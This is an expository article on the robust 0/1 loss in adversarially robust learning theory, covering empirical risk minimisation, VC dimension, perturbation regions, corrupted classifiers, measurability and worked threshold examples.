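# The robust 0/1 loss: counting a classifier wrong if any point in a perturbation region is misclassified

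## The ordinary 0/1 loss and empirical risk minimisation

The robust 0/1 loss scores a classifier, a function that assigns a label to every input. It counts the classifier as wrong on an example if the classifier mislabels any point in a region attached to that example, whereas the ordinary 0/1 loss checks only the example itself. People want the stricter score because an image classifier can be right about a picture and wrong about an altered copy that looks the same, and a test on the original picture alone would miss the mistake. Researchers call these altered copies adversarial examples. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) produced them by searching for a hardly perceptible change that maximised a network's prediction error, and the same change could fool a second network trained on different data. In an illustration from *DeepFool* (2015),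 a network labels a picture "whale" and a minimally altered version "turtle". *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) still starts from the same puzzle, using a panda as its example.

The theory of the robust loss takes its vocabulary, and many of its proofs, from the theory of the ordinary one.

### Loss, risk and empirical risk

An example is a pair (x, y). The input x might be a list of p numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a picture, and the label y is −1 or +1. The 0/1 loss of a classifier h on the example is 1 if h(x) ≠ y and 0 if h(x) = y.

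Examples are pairs of inputs and labels drawn from a probability distribution D. The risk of h, written R(h), is its expected loss on a fresh example from D. Since the loss is either 0 or 1, the risk is the probability that h mislabels a fresh example. The learner does not know D, so it cannot compute the risk. It can compute the empirical risk R_n(h), which is the fraction of mislabelled examples in a training sample of n independent draws from D. A classifier that makes 3 mistakes on 200 training examples has an empirical risk of 0.015, but its risk may be a good deal higher.

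Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, returns a classifier with the lowest empirical risk. If every function is a candidate, ERM can fail completely. For example, a rule that stores the training labels and predicts −1 for every other input has an empirical risk of 0, as long as no training input appears with both labels. But if half of all examples are labelled +1 and inputs never repeat, as when they are drawn from a continuous distribution, its risk is 1/2, the same as random guessing. The usual remedy is to fix a set of candidate classifiers, called a hypothesis class H, before looking at the data, and to restrict ERM to H. Even the best classifier in H may then have a high risk. Avoiding this is up to whoever picks H, and the theory covers only how close the learner's risk comes to the best risk in H.

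### Thresholds on a line

Let x be a real number and let H be the infinite set of threshold classifiers h_t, one for each real number t, where h_t(x) = +1 if x is at least t and −1 otherwise. Suppose that the true labels come from some threshold t*. ERM then returns a t greater than every training point labelled −1 and no greater than any training point labelled +1, and h_t errs only on inputs between t and t*.

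To bound the probability between t and t*, we mark off a strip of probability ε on each side of t*. If the sample contains a point in each strip, t cannot lie beyond either strip, so the risk is at most ε. All n draws miss a given strip with probability (1−ε)^n, which is at most e^(−εn). The probability that they miss at least one of the two strips is therefore at most 2e^(−εn), which falls to δ once n reaches ln(2/δ)/ε. For ε = δ = 0.05, 74 examples suffice for every continuous distribution of inputs.

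A learner can therefore choose among infinitely many threshold classifiers using 74 examples, because thresholds can label a given set of points in very few ways. Each threshold labels the points below it −1 and the rest +1, so thresholds produce only n+1 of the 2^n possible labellings of n distinct points. For ten points, that is 11 out of 1,024.

### Shattering, VC dimension and Sauer's lemma

A class H shatters a set of points if, for every way of assigning −1 and +1 to those points, some classifier in H produces that assignment. The VC (Vapnik–Chervonenkis) dimension of H, written d, is the size of the largest set that H shatters. If H shatters arbitrarily large sets, d is infinite.

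Thresholds have d = 1. They shatter any single point a, because t = a labels it +1 and t = a+1 labels it −1. They cannot shatter a pair a < b, because any threshold that labels a with +1 also labels b with +1. Intervals (+1 inside, −1 outside) have dimension 2, because no interval can label three points +1, −1, +1 in order. Rectangles in the plane with sides parallel to the axes have dimension 4, and half-spaces in p dimensions have dimension p+1. In these examples d tracks the number of parameters that describe a classifier, but it does not always do so. The class of classifiers that label x with +1 when sin(θx) is positive has one parameter, θ, and infinite VC dimension.

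If H shatters a set of 2n points, no learner can guarantee low risk from n examples. Let D be uniform on those points and choose their labels by coin flips. A sample of n examples reveals at most half of the labels and gives no information about the rest, so any learner mislabels half of the unseen points on average, and its average risk is at least 1/4. Therefore, for at least one fixed labelling, the learner has a risk of 1/8 or more with probability at least 1/7, even though H contains a perfect classifier for every labelling. If d is infinite, this happens at every sample size.

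By Sauer's lemma, a class of finite VC dimension d can label n points in at most (en/d)^d ways when n ≥ d. For fixed d, this bound grows like a power of n instead of doubling with each new point. With d = 10 and n = 1,000, it is about 2 × 10^24, against roughly 10^301 possible labellings. The proof uses induction to show something slightly stronger, that the number of ways a class can label a set of points is at most the number of subsets it shatters, counting the empty subset. Since H shatters no set of more than d points, the number of labellings is at most the number of subsets with at most d points, and (en/d)^d is a convenient upper bound on that number. For d = 1 there are n+1 such subsets, and thresholds achieve exactly that many labellings.

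### Uniform convergence

If we fix a classifier h before drawing the sample, its empirical risk R_n(h) is an average of n independent zeros and ones with mean R(h). By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, the probability that R_n(h) and R(h) differ by more than ε is at most 2e^(−2nε²). This bound does not apply directly to the output of ERM, because the learner picks that classifier after seeing the data. It picks the classifier because it made few mistakes on those data, and some of that success may be luck.

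Uniform convergence deals with this by asking for accuracy across the whole class at once: with probability at least 1−δ, R_n(h) and R(h) differ by at most ε for every h in H. When that holds, ERM is safe. Write ĥ for the output of ERM and h* for the best classifier in H. Then

R(ĥ) ≤ R_n(ĥ) + ε ≤ R_n(h*) + ε ≤ R(h*) + 2ε.

The outer inequalities follow from uniform convergence, and the middle one holds because ĥ has the lowest empirical risk in the class. Using ε/2 in place of ε brings the risk of ĥ within ε of the lowest risk in the class.

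For a finite class of N classifiers, uniform convergence follows from adding up the N failure probabilities. The total is at most 2N·e^(−2nε²), so the required sample size depends on the size of the class only through ln N. This sum gives no useful bound for an infinite class, so the classical proof replaces the true risk with the error rate on a second, hypothetical sample of n examples. Only the classifiers' behaviour on the 2n points then matters, and Sauer's lemma limits the number of distinct behaviours to (2en/d)^d. The logarithm of that number, d·ln(2en/d), is small compared with n once n is much larger than d, so the exponential factor shrinks faster than the number of behaviours grows. This argument bounds the gap between risk and empirical risk by a term of order √(d·log(n/d)/n), and a more careful technique called chaining removes the logarithm.

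### PAC learning and its price in examples

Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework of probably approximately correct (PAC) learning turns this into a definition of learnability. In the agnostic setting, H is learnable if there is a learner such that, for every ε and δ between 0 and 1, some sample size n guarantees that, whatever the distribution D, the learner's output has risk within ε of the best risk in H with probability at least 1−δ. The realizable setting allows only distributions for which some classifier in H has zero risk, so the output must have risk at most ε with the same probability. The sample complexity is the number of examples that suffices, which may depend on H, ε and δ, but not on D. It doesn't measure computing time, and ERM is very slow for some classes.

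A proper learner, such as ERM, always outputs a member of H. An improper learner may output any classifier, such as a majority vote among several members of H, which may not itself belong to H. For example, if each classifier in H labels one interval +1, a majority vote among the intervals from 0 to 3, from 0 to 1 and from 2 to 3 labels 0.5 and 2.5 as +1, because each lies in two of the three intervals. It labels 1.5 as −1, because that point lies in only one. The points labelled +1 therefore form two separate intervals, so the vote is not in H.

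The central classical theorem says that a class is PAC learnable exactly when its VC dimension is finite. This holds in both settings, and ERM is enough to learn it, so for the ordinary loss nobody needs to look beyond proper learners. The optimal sample complexities are, up to constant factors,

- (d + log(1/δ))/ε in the realizable setting;
- (d + log(1/δ))/ε² in the agnostic setting.

Tightening ε from 0.1 to 0.01 therefore multiplies the leading term in the sample complexity by 10 in the realizable setting and by 100 in the agnostic one. The difference arises because, if a perfect classifier exists, one mistake is enough to rule a candidate out, and a candidate whose risk exceeds ε makes no mistakes on n examples with probability at most e^(−εn). Without a perfect classifier, every candidate makes mistakes, and the learner may have to distinguish error rates of 30 and 31 per cent using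 observed rates that fluctuate by roughly 1/√n.

Even without noisy labels, H may contain no perfect classifier. Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning*, study the case where each input has a single correct label but the labelling rule may lie outside H. Ben-David and Urner proved in 2014 that for some classes the required sample size still grows as 1/ε² in this case. For other classes, it grows only as nearly 1/ε.

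Whether ERM attains the optimal rate depends on the setting. In the agnostic setting, its rate is optimal in terms of d and n. *Revisiting Agnostic PAC Learning* (Hanneke, Larsen and Zhivotovskiy, 2024) shows that when the rate is also allowed to depend on τ, the risk of the best classifier in H, ERM and every other proper learner miss the optimal rate by a factor of √ln(1/τ). In the realizable setting, the general guarantee for ERM is of order (d·log(1/ε) + log(1/δ))/ε, and some versions of ERM cannot avoid the log(1/ε) factor. *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (Hanneke, 2015) removes this factor with an improper learner, a majority vote among classifiers trained on carefully chosen, overlapping parts of the sample.

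A much simpler vote also works. In *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) split the sample into three equal blocks, run ERM on each, and take a majority vote of the three classifiers. The vote is wrong at a point only if at least two of the classifiers are wrong there. One ERM classifier may have an error region that is too large by a logarithmic factor, but two classifiers from independent blocks rarely err in the same places, and they prove that the overlap is small enough for the optimal rate. Their constant is 10^7, so the theorem describes how the error scales but gives no usable sample size. For the ordinary loss, ERM already learns without voting, and voting only removes a logarithmic factor. The same two rates are the standard of comparison for the robust loss, and according to *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026), robust learning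 can match them up to constants.

### Counting losses instead of labels

Uniform convergence is a statement about losses, while Sauer's lemma counts labels. The proof needs a bridge between the two, and for the ordinary loss the bridge is so short that textbooks tend to cross it without comment. Each classifier h in H defines a loss function, which sends an example (x, y) to 1 if h(x) ≠ y and to 0 otherwise. Together these functions form the loss class of H. **For the ordinary 0/1 loss, the loss class has exactly the same VC dimension as H.**

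To see this, suppose first that H shatters the points x_1, …, x_k, and label each of them +1. The loss on (x_i, +1) is 1 exactly when h(x_i) = −1. Since H produces every labelling of the points, every pattern of losses occurs, and the loss class shatters the k examples. Conversely, suppose that the loss class shatters k labelled examples. No input can appear with both labels, because every classifier would misclassify exactly one of those two examples, and the pattern with zero loss on both could not occur. The k inputs are therefore distinct. Since y_i and the loss on (x_i, y_i) determine h(x_i), H produces every labelling of the inputs and so shatters them.

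A bound on d therefore controls everything ERM relies on. The step from losses back to labels requires the loss at (x, y) to depend on h only at x. *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly* (Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro, 2019) shows that if the loss depends on h across a region around x, the loss class can have an arbitrarily large VC dimension even when H has VC dimension 1.

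## How the robust 0/1 loss is defined

The definition needs a perturbation map U, which ordinary classification lacks. The map assigns each input x a perturbation region U(x), the set of points that may replace x at test time. If x is a picture, U(x) might contain every picture in which each pixel differs from the same pixel of x by at most some small amount.

The robust 0/1 loss of a classifier h on a labelled example (x, y) is

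ℓ_U(h; x, y) = 1 if some z in U(x) has h(z) ≠ y, and 0 otherwise.

Bhattacharjee, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Empirical Risk Minimization with Tolerance*, write the loss in this form and point out that h gets a loss of 0 only if it labels the whole region y. Many other papers write the same loss as a supremum:

ℓ_U(h; x, y) = sup over z in U(x) of 1[h(z) ≠ y],

where 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in the brackets is true and 0 if it is false. An infinite set of numbers may have a supremum (a least upper bound) without having a largest member, but that cannot happen here, because every number in the set is 0 or 1. The supremum is 1 if h mislabels at least one point of U(x) and 0 if it mislabels none, so the two formulas agree on every non-empty region. The first is usually easier to use in a proof. The second displays the ordinary loss inside the supremum, where one can swap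 it for a smoother function.

The loss on an example is the same whether h mislabels a single point of U(x) or every point.

### Robust risk and robust empirical risk minimisation

The robust risk R_U(h) is the expected robust loss on a fresh example (x, y) from D, which is the probability that the region around x contains at least one point that h labels differently from y. The empirical robust risk is the average robust loss over the n training examples. Robust empirical risk minimisation, or RERM, returns a classifier in H with the lowest empirical robust risk. Such a classifier always exists because an average of n zeros and ones can take only n + 1 values. There are often many such classifiers, and RERM may return any of them. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, treats adversarial training, the usual practical method, as a heuristic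 version of RERM.

Montasser and colleagues define robust PAC learning by replacing the risk in the ordinary definition with the robust risk. The sample size may then depend on U as well as H, ε and δ, but still not on D.

Hoeffding's inequality still applies to the empirical robust risk of a single classifier chosen before the sample is drawn. Any new difficulty must come from controlling all the classifiers in H at once.

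### Who knows what, and when

The literature usually describes the choice of z as the move of an adversary. In the account of Cullina, Bhagoji and Mittal (2018), in *PAC-learning in the presence of evasion adversaries*, the events come in this order:

1. The learner receives n clean training examples from D and returns a classifier h.
2. Nature draws a fresh example (x, y) from D.
3. The adversary sees x and y and picks a point z in U(x).
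4. The classifier receives z and has to predict y.

Taking the maximum in the loss amounts to assuming that the adversary also knows h and picks a point that h mislabels whenever U(x) contains one. The loss still makes sense when nobody is attacking the system, because it also gives a guarantee against accidental changes that stay inside the region.

At step 4 the classifier receives z but not x, so it cannot look up the original to undo the change. The learner receives only the original training inputs and has to work out their regions to compute the empirical robust risk, which is why *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* states that the learner knows U. Montasser (2023) devotes a chapter of *Theoretical Foundations of Adversarially Robust Learning* to the separate problem of learning without knowing U, where the learner can call attack procedures instead of using a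 description of U.

The adversary can change the input but not the label. The loss compares h(z) with y, the label of the original x. Some other definitions of error under perturbation compare h(z) with the correct label of z.

The robust 0/1 loss concerns attacks on test inputs, which security researchers call evasion, rather than attacks on the training set, which they call poisoning. A spammer who respells a word to get past a finished spam filter is evading it, while someone who slips mislabelled messages into the filter's training data is poisoning it. The two kinds of adversary also have different powers. Feige, Mansour and Schapire (2015), in *Learning and inference in the presence of corrupted inputs*, contrast their test-time model with the older malicious-noise model, in which the adversary may corrupt a small fraction of the examples in any way. Their own adversary may alter every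 test input, but only within the perturbation region.

### The usual regions

The most common region U(x) is a ball of radius r, which contains every point within distance r of x. The choice of distance matters a great deal when inputs have many coordinates. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change in any one coordinate, so every pixel may change by up to r at the same time. With the Euclidean distance, the squares of the changes must add up to at most r². A picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 coordinates, so changing every pixel by r gives an ℓ∞ distance of r but a Euclidean distance of √784·r, or 28r. A radius reported without the distance is therefore of little use to the reader.

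Other perturbation regions are finite lists of edited inputs. Feige and colleagues give the example of a program that decides which employees deserve a bonus, using data from a manager who can round an employee's hours up or down and overstate or understate the employee's part in a finished project. If each of these two entries can stay the same, go up or go down, U(x) has nine members. The learner needs only this list, not a distance between inputs. In their general model, each input has at most m corrupted versions, and each corrupted version comes from at most m inputs.

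Much of the theory allows U(x) to be any set. It may be large for one input and tiny for another, or consist of scattered pieces, and z may belong to U(x) even if x does not belong to U(z). Few people would want such regions in an application, but allowing them is useful because a guarantee that holds for every U also covers balls, lists of edits and any region proposed later. However, a proof that learning fails for some strange U does not show whether it fails for balls.

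Enlarging the regions never lowers the loss, whatever their shape. If U(x) is a subset of V(x) for every x, any mistake in U(x) is also a mistake in V(x), so each classifier's robust risk under V is at least its robust risk under U. Cullina and colleagues note that the lowest robust risk in H cannot fall either.

### A worked example with thresholds

The threshold classifier h_t labels x with +1 if x is at least t and with −1 otherwise. Let U(x) be the interval [x − 0.5, x + 0.5], and let the training sample be (1, −1), (2, −1), (2.6, +1) and (4, +1).

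For an example labelled −1, the point most likely to cause a mistake is the right end of its interval. If h_t labels x + 0.5 correctly, it labels the rest of the interval correctly too. The robust loss on (x, −1) is therefore 1 exactly when t ≤ x + 0.5. For an example labelled +1 the left end decides, and the loss is 1 exactly when t > x − 0.5. This gives four conditions:

- h_t has a robust loss of 1 on (1, −1) if t ≤ 1.5;
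- on (2, −1) if t ≤ 2.5;
- on (2.6, +1) if t > 2.1;
- on (4, +1) if t > 3.5.

| Threshold t | Training inputs that h_t mislabels | Empirical risk | Examples with robust loss 1 | Empirical robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 2 | 1/4 | (2, −1) | 1/4 |
| 2.1 | none | 0 | (2, −1) | 1/4 |
| 2.3 | none | 0 | (2, −1) and (2.6, +1) | 1/2 |
| 2.6 | none | 0 | (2.6, +1) | 1/4 |
| 3 | 2.6 | 1/4 | (2.6, +1) | 1/4 |

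The thresholds 2.1, 2.3 and 2.6 all have an empirical risk of 0, so ERM may return any of them, but their robust losses differ. Even though 2.3 lies halfway between the two classes, at this radius it is too close to the nearest example on each side. Its empirical robust risk is 1/2, and no threshold has a higher one on this sample. Moving the threshold to 2.1 or 2.6 makes it far enough from one of those two examples, but it is still too close to the other.

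No threshold reaches an empirical robust risk of 0, because t would have to be both above 2.5 and at most 2.1. A richer hypothesis class would not help, because the regions of 2 (1.5 to 2.5) and 2.6 (2.1 to 3.1) both contain 2.3. Any classifier gives 2.3 a single label, which is wrong for one of the two examples.

RERM returns a threshold in (1.5, 2.1] or (2.5, 3.5]. It may well return 1.8 or 3, each of which mislabels an unperturbed training input, even though other thresholds mislabel none. The empirical robust risk is the same at 1.8 and 2.1, because the loss on an example is already 1 if h_t is wrong anywhere in the region, and it stays 1 if h_t is also wrong at x.

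How often this happens depends on the radius. The inputs 2 and 2.6 are 0.6 apart, so for any radius below 0.3 their regions are disjoint and some threshold has an empirical robust risk of 0. For example, the threshold 2.3 has no robust mistakes at radius 0.2.

### Corrupted classifiers

Cullina and colleagues found a way to move the region out of the loss and into the classifier. Given h, they define a corrupted classifier h̃ with three possible outputs:

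- h̃(x) = +1 if h labels every point of U(x) with +1;
- h̃(x) = −1 if h labels every point of U(x) with −1;
- h̃(x) = ⊥ if h uses both labels somewhere in U(x).

The symbol ⊥ differs from both +1 and −1, so it counts as a mistake whatever y is. The ordinary 0/1 loss of the corrupted classifier h̃ at (x, y) is then 1 exactly when h mislabels some point of U(x), so **the robust risk of h equals the ordinary risk of h̃**.

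For a threshold t and radius r, the corrupted classifier outputs −1 below t − r, ⊥ from t − r up to but not including t + r, and +1 from t + r upward. With t = 2.3 and r = 0.5, the ⊥ zone runs from 1.8 to 2.8 and contains both 2 and 2.6, the two robust mistakes in the table. With t = 2.1, the zone runs from 1.6 to 2.6 and excludes 2.6, so only one mistake remains. For a half-space, the corrupted classifier likewise outputs ⊥ in a band along the boundary.

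The classical argument about loss classes fails here because the losses no longer determine the labels. A loss of 1 on (x, +1) could now mean an output of −1 or ⊥, and one classifier can have a loss of 1 on both (x, +1) and (x, −1). Cullina and colleagues therefore count the loss patterns of the corrupted classifiers directly and apply the standard proofs to those patterns.

Montasser and colleagues say that robust learning cannot, in general, be phrased as supervised learning with a modified class or loss. Adding a third output does not reduce it to ordinary learning, because the equality of risks holds for one classifier at a time and only for functions that are the corrupted version of some h. In the example above, a function of x that outputs −1 at 2 and +1 at 2.6 has no loss on either example, so an ordinary learner could return it. But it is not the corrupted version of any classifier,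 since the two regions overlap, and it would be useless at test time, when only z is available.

In *Adversarial VC-dimension and Sample Complexity of Neural Networks*, Qi and Wilder (2019) extend the construction to more than two labels. Their corrupted classifier outputs h(x) if h is constant on the region and ⊥ if it is not. They also propose a version that tolerates small differences in output within the region, for cases where a distance between outputs is defined. They reason that a self-driving car that mistakes a truck for a car has probably made a less serious error than one that mistakes a person for a car.

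### Empty regions and regions without x

Most papers require U(x) to be non-empty, so that the adversary always has a point to choose. If the region is empty, the first form of the loss is 0 because there is no misclassified point, while the supremum form needs a convention for the empty set. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* allows empty regions and sets their loss to 0 for every classifier.

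The formulas do not require x to belong to U(x). Balls always contain their centre, and informal descriptions tend to assume that U(x) contains x. Montasser's thesis, for example, describes the robust risk in words as the probability of a mistake on x or on any perturbation of it, but the formula beside it covers only the points in U(x). The difference matters if every picture goes through lossy compression before it reaches the classifier. U(x) would then naturally contain only compressed copies, and a mistake on the uncompressed original would not count. Feige and colleagues allow the original and corrupted inputs to come from two separate sets, in which case h(x) may not be defined.

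### Why the robust risk may not exist

The robust risk is a probability, and probabilities are defined only for measurable sets, roughly those that can be built from intervals in countably many steps. For the ordinary risk, it is enough to assume that the inputs the classifier labels +1 form a measurable set. For the robust risk, this may not be enough. An example (x, +1) has a robust loss of 1 if the region around x contains some z with h(z) = −1, so the set of such x is a union, over all such z, of the inputs whose regions contain z. This union can be uncountable, and only countable unions of measurable sets are guaranteed to be measurable.

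The robust risk can be undefined, as the following example shows. Let x be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 with label +1 throughout, and let B be a subset of that interval that has no well-defined length. (The axiom of choice implies that such sets exist.) For each number s in B, define an edit that sends s to s − 2 and leaves every other number alone. Each edit affects only one input, which has probability 0. Let U(x) be the set of results of applying each of these edits to x. It contains x and x − 2 if x is in B, and only x if it isn't. The threshold classifier h_0 labels x correctly and x − 2 incorrectly, so its robust loss is 1 exactly on B. Its robust risk would be the probability of B, which is undefined.

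Papers handle this problem by assuming that certain sets are measurable. Cullina and colleagues require that, for each point z, the inputs whose regions contain z form a measurable set. The construction above satisfies that condition, since each z is in the regions of at most two inputs, so arbitrary regions require a stronger assumption. *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* assumes that for every measurable set A, the inputs whose regions intersect A form a measurable set. Applying this assumption to the set of points that h labels −1 and to the set that it labels +1 shows that the robust risk of h is well defined. The same preprint makes further assumptions about the classifiers its learner builds, and notes that a finite VC dimension does not imply them.

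The robust risk is well defined for the usual regions. With a finite list of measurable edits, the loss is the maximum of finitely many measurable functions, so it is measurable. With open balls, the set of inputs whose regions meet A is a union of open balls, so it is open and therefore measurable. For closed balls, a classical theorem on projections of sets shows that the robust risk is still well defined. Montasser and colleagues address measurability only in a footnote.

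### Where the definition comes from

The loss grew out of work on games between a predictor and an adversary. In *Robust Probabilistic Inference* (2015), Mansour, Rubinstein and Tennenholtz studied a predictor who wants to infer the state of nature from observations that an adversary modifies. As Feige and colleagues describe the model, the adversary picks one of m modification rules before nature draws the input.

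Feige and colleagues let the adversary choose after seeing the input, which makes the adversary stronger. In the threshold example, suppose the threshold is 2.3 and the adversary can only add or subtract 0.5. If it must add 0.5 to every input, the only mistake is on 2, which becomes 2.5. If it must subtract 0.5 from every input, the only mistake is on 2.6, which becomes 2.1. Either way the error rate is 1/4. An adversary that chooses separately for each input causes both mistakes, so the error rate is 1/2, which is the empirical robust risk in the table. One can describe this stronger adversary in the older model, but only by listing a rule for every combination of choices. Two possible edits and four inputs give 16 rules, and m edits and N inputs give m^N.

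The 2015 definition is the expected value of the maximum loss over a known finite set of corruptions of each input. For a single classifier, this is the robust risk. Feige and colleagues also let the learner return a mixture of classifiers, whose loss is the largest fraction of them that err on any one corruption of the input. Their input space was finite, and their bound on the sample size grew with the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the hypothesis class, so it did not cover infinite classes such as thresholds. Cullina and colleagues replaced the finite sets with a general relation between inputs and their possible replacements, and used VC dimension in their analysis. In 2019, Montasser and colleagues gave the definition its present form, with a map U that can assign any non-empty set to each input. They asked which hypothesis classes are learnable under this definition when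 the learner need not return a member of the class.

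## When the robust loss equals the ordinary loss

If U(x) = {x}, the classifier can only receive x itself at test time, so the robust 0/1 loss of h on (x, y) is 1 exactly when h(x) ≠ y, which is the ordinary 0/1 loss. If U(x) = {x} for every x, the robust risk equals the ordinary risk and RERM is the same as ERM. Robust learnability then agrees with ordinary learnability, as Montasser and colleagues noted in 2019. The most familiar case is when each U(x) is a ball of radius 0.

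Conversely, if the two losses agree for every classifier and every labelled example, then U(x) = {x} for every x. Suppose U(x) contains some point z other than x, and take the classifier that labels z with −1 and everything else with +1. On the example (x, +1), its ordinary loss is 0 and its robust loss is 1, so the losses disagree. U(x) therefore contains no point besides x. It cannot be empty either, because an empty region gives every classifier a robust loss of 0, including those that mislabel x.

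This proof needs a classifier that singles out one point, and a hypothesis class may not contain one. The result still holds for thresholds, because a threshold placed at the larger of two numbers gives them different labels, but it fails for some other classes. Suppose the inputs are colour pictures, every classifier in H first converts its input to greyscale, and U(x) contains all pictures with the same greyscale version as x. Each classifier then gives every picture in U(x) the same label, so its two losses are equal even though the regions are large.

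### Splitting the robust risk

For a single classifier h, suppose that x belongs to U(x). If h mislabels x, both losses are 1, because x is itself a mislabelled point of the region. If h labels x correctly, the ordinary loss is 0, and the robust loss is 0 only if h also labels the rest of U(x) correctly. The losses therefore differ in just one situation, when h is right at x and wrong somewhere else in U(x). In particular, they agree for both labels wherever h is constant on U(x). Taking probabilities gives

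R_U(h) = R(h) + P[h(x) = y, but h(z) ≠ y for some z in U(x)].

Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) state this identity for balls in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*. They call the first term the natural error and the second the boundary error, because a correctly classified x contributes to the second term when x lies within distance r of the decision boundary, where the classifier's label changes.

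*Sample Complexity of Adversarially Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* (2020) expresses the same quantity differently. It calls a classifier robust at x if the classifier is constant on the ball around x, and counts the examples on which the classifier is inaccurate or not robust. Both failures can occur on the same example, so adding their frequencies may overcount. In the earlier sample of four examples, with radius 0.5, the classifier with threshold 1.8 mislabels the input 2 and is also not constant on the ball around 2. It is accurate and robust on the other three examples, so the empirical robust risk is 1/4, while adding the two frequencies would give 1/2.

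Zhang and colleagues illustrate the difference between the two losses with a striped distribution. The input x is uniform between 0 and 1, and the correct label alternates between +1 and −1 across ten stripes of width 0.1. A perturbation can move x by up to r = 0.1. A classifier that follows the stripes labels every unperturbed input correctly, so its ordinary loss is 0, but every input is within 0.1 of a stripe with the other label, so its robust loss is 1. A classifier that always answers +1 is wrong on half the inputs, and perturbations never change its answer, so both losses are 1/2.

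| Classifier | Ordinary risk | Boundary error | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always +1 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

If every perturbation region contains its own input, the robust risk is at least the ordinary risk, because the boundary error cannot be negative. A classifier with a robust risk of 0.05 therefore makes mistakes on at most 5 per cent of unperturbed inputs, and a distribution that is realizable for the robust loss is also realizable for the ordinary loss. The converse does not always hold. If H contains only the two classifiers in the table, the striped distribution is realizable for the ordinary loss but not for the robust loss.

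A learner can come close to the lowest robust risk in H without coming close to the lowest ordinary risk in H. With those two classifiers, a learner that always answers +1 has the lowest robust risk, but its ordinary risk is 1/2 above the lowest.

### Changing the size of the region

Since enlarging a region never lowers a classifier's robust loss, Cullina and colleagues conclude that a learner designed for a strong adversary has a risk at least as low against a weaker one. But the gap between the learner's risk and the lowest risk in H may grow when the regions shrink, because the lowest risk may fall by more. In the striped example, always answering +1 is optimal at r = 0.1, but at r = 0 it still has a risk of 1/2, while the other classifier has a risk of 0.

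With balls, one can follow the loss as the radius grows from 0. For a correctly labelled x, the robust loss stays at 0 until the ball reaches a point that h labels differently, and from then on it is 1. The robust risk at radius r is therefore the ordinary risk plus the probability that x is correctly labelled and has a mislabelled point within r. On the four training examples (1, −1), (2, −1), (2.6, +1) and (4, +1), the threshold 2.3 has an empirical robust risk of

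- 0 for radii below 0.3;
- 1/4 at 0.3, where the ball around 2 reaches 2.3 but the ball around 2.6 does not yet contain a point below 2.3;
- 1/2 from just above 0.3;
- 3/4 from 1.3, where the ball around 1 also reaches 2.3;
- 1 for radii above 1.7.

As r shrinks to 0, the robust risk of a fixed classifier falls to its ordinary risk, provided that inputs land on the decision boundary with probability 0. This does not imply that the best robust classifier approaches the best ordinary one, because a different classifier may be best at each radius.

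All of this requires x to belong to U(x). *Efficiently Learning Adversarially Robust Halfspaces with Noise* (Montasser, Goel and colleagues, 2020) includes that condition, whereas the 2019 definition requires only that U(x) be non-empty. Under the weaker condition, the robust risk can be lower than the ordinary risk by as much as 1. Let x be uniform between 0 and 1, let every label be +1, and let U(x) be the interval from x + 2 to x + 3. A classifier that predicts +1 only above 1.5 mislabels every original input, so its ordinary risk is 1. But it correctly labels every point in each U(x), so its robust risk is 0.

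The general identity has a third term to account for this:

R_U(h) = R(h) + P[right at x, wrong somewhere in U(x)] − P[wrong at x, right throughout U(x)].

If x belongs to U(x), the last event is impossible and the earlier formula holds. If it doesn't, adding x to U(x) makes mistakes on the original input count as well. The robust risk is then at least as large as both the ordinary risk and the robust risk under the old region.

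### Regions with a single point

Suppose each region consists of one point, φ(x), which may differ from x. The lossy compression mentioned earlier produces such regions if each picture has only one compressed version. The robust loss of h on (x, y) is 1 exactly when h(φ(x)) ≠ y, so it is the ordinary loss of the classifier that applies φ and then h. A learner that knows φ can apply it to every training input, run ERM on the results, and rely on the classical guarantees. Replacing x with φ(x) may make the best risk in H much worse, but it adds no new difficulty to learning.

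In particular, composing with φ does not increase the VC dimension. If the composite classifiers shatter x_1, …, x_k, the points φ(x_1), …, φ(x_k) must all be different, because a composite classifier gives two inputs the same label if φ sends them to the same point. H then shatters these k points, so k is at most d. The dimension can shrink to 0 if φ sends every input to the same point, because each composite classifier is then constant. With thresholds and φ(x) = x², the composite classifiers output +1 outside an interval centred at 0 (or everywhere) and −1 inside it. Only the constant one behaves like a threshold on the line, but the dimension is still 1, because the sets labelled +1 are nested.

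The same bound holds if the replacement may depend on the label. Suppose a fixed rule picks one point of U(x) for each labelled example (x, y), and each classifier's loss on (x, y) is 1 if it misclassifies that point and 0 otherwise. These loss functions have VC dimension at most d, by the argument used earlier for the ordinary loss class. For any particular h, some rule picks a point that h misclassifies whenever U(x) contains one, and the loss of h under that rule equals its robust loss.

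A single rule works for every h in H when H is the class of thresholds and the perturbation regions are intervals of radius r, because the label alone determines which end of the interval decides the loss, as in the worked example. The robust loss class of thresholds therefore has VC dimension at most 1. For most classes, the worst point changes with h, so no single rule works for the whole class and the bound for fixed rules does not apply to the robust loss class. The bound is still useful in proofs, and Montasser applies it to one rule at a time to show that a vote among robust minimisers succeeds.

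### Linear classifiers and margins

A linear classifier gives x the score w·x + b and predicts the sign of the score. Here w is a list of p weights, w·x is the sum of the products w_i x_i, and b is a fixed offset. Let U(x) be the ball of radius r in some norm, and count a score of 0 as a mistake for either label. The robust loss then has a closed form:

**ℓ_U(h; x, y) = 1 exactly when y(w·x + b) ≤ r‖w‖\*.**

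The dual norm ‖w‖\* is the largest value of w·u over all u of norm at most 1. It is the Euclidean norm √(w_1² + … + w_p²) for Euclidean balls and the sum of absolute values |w_1| + … + |w_p| for ℓ∞ balls.

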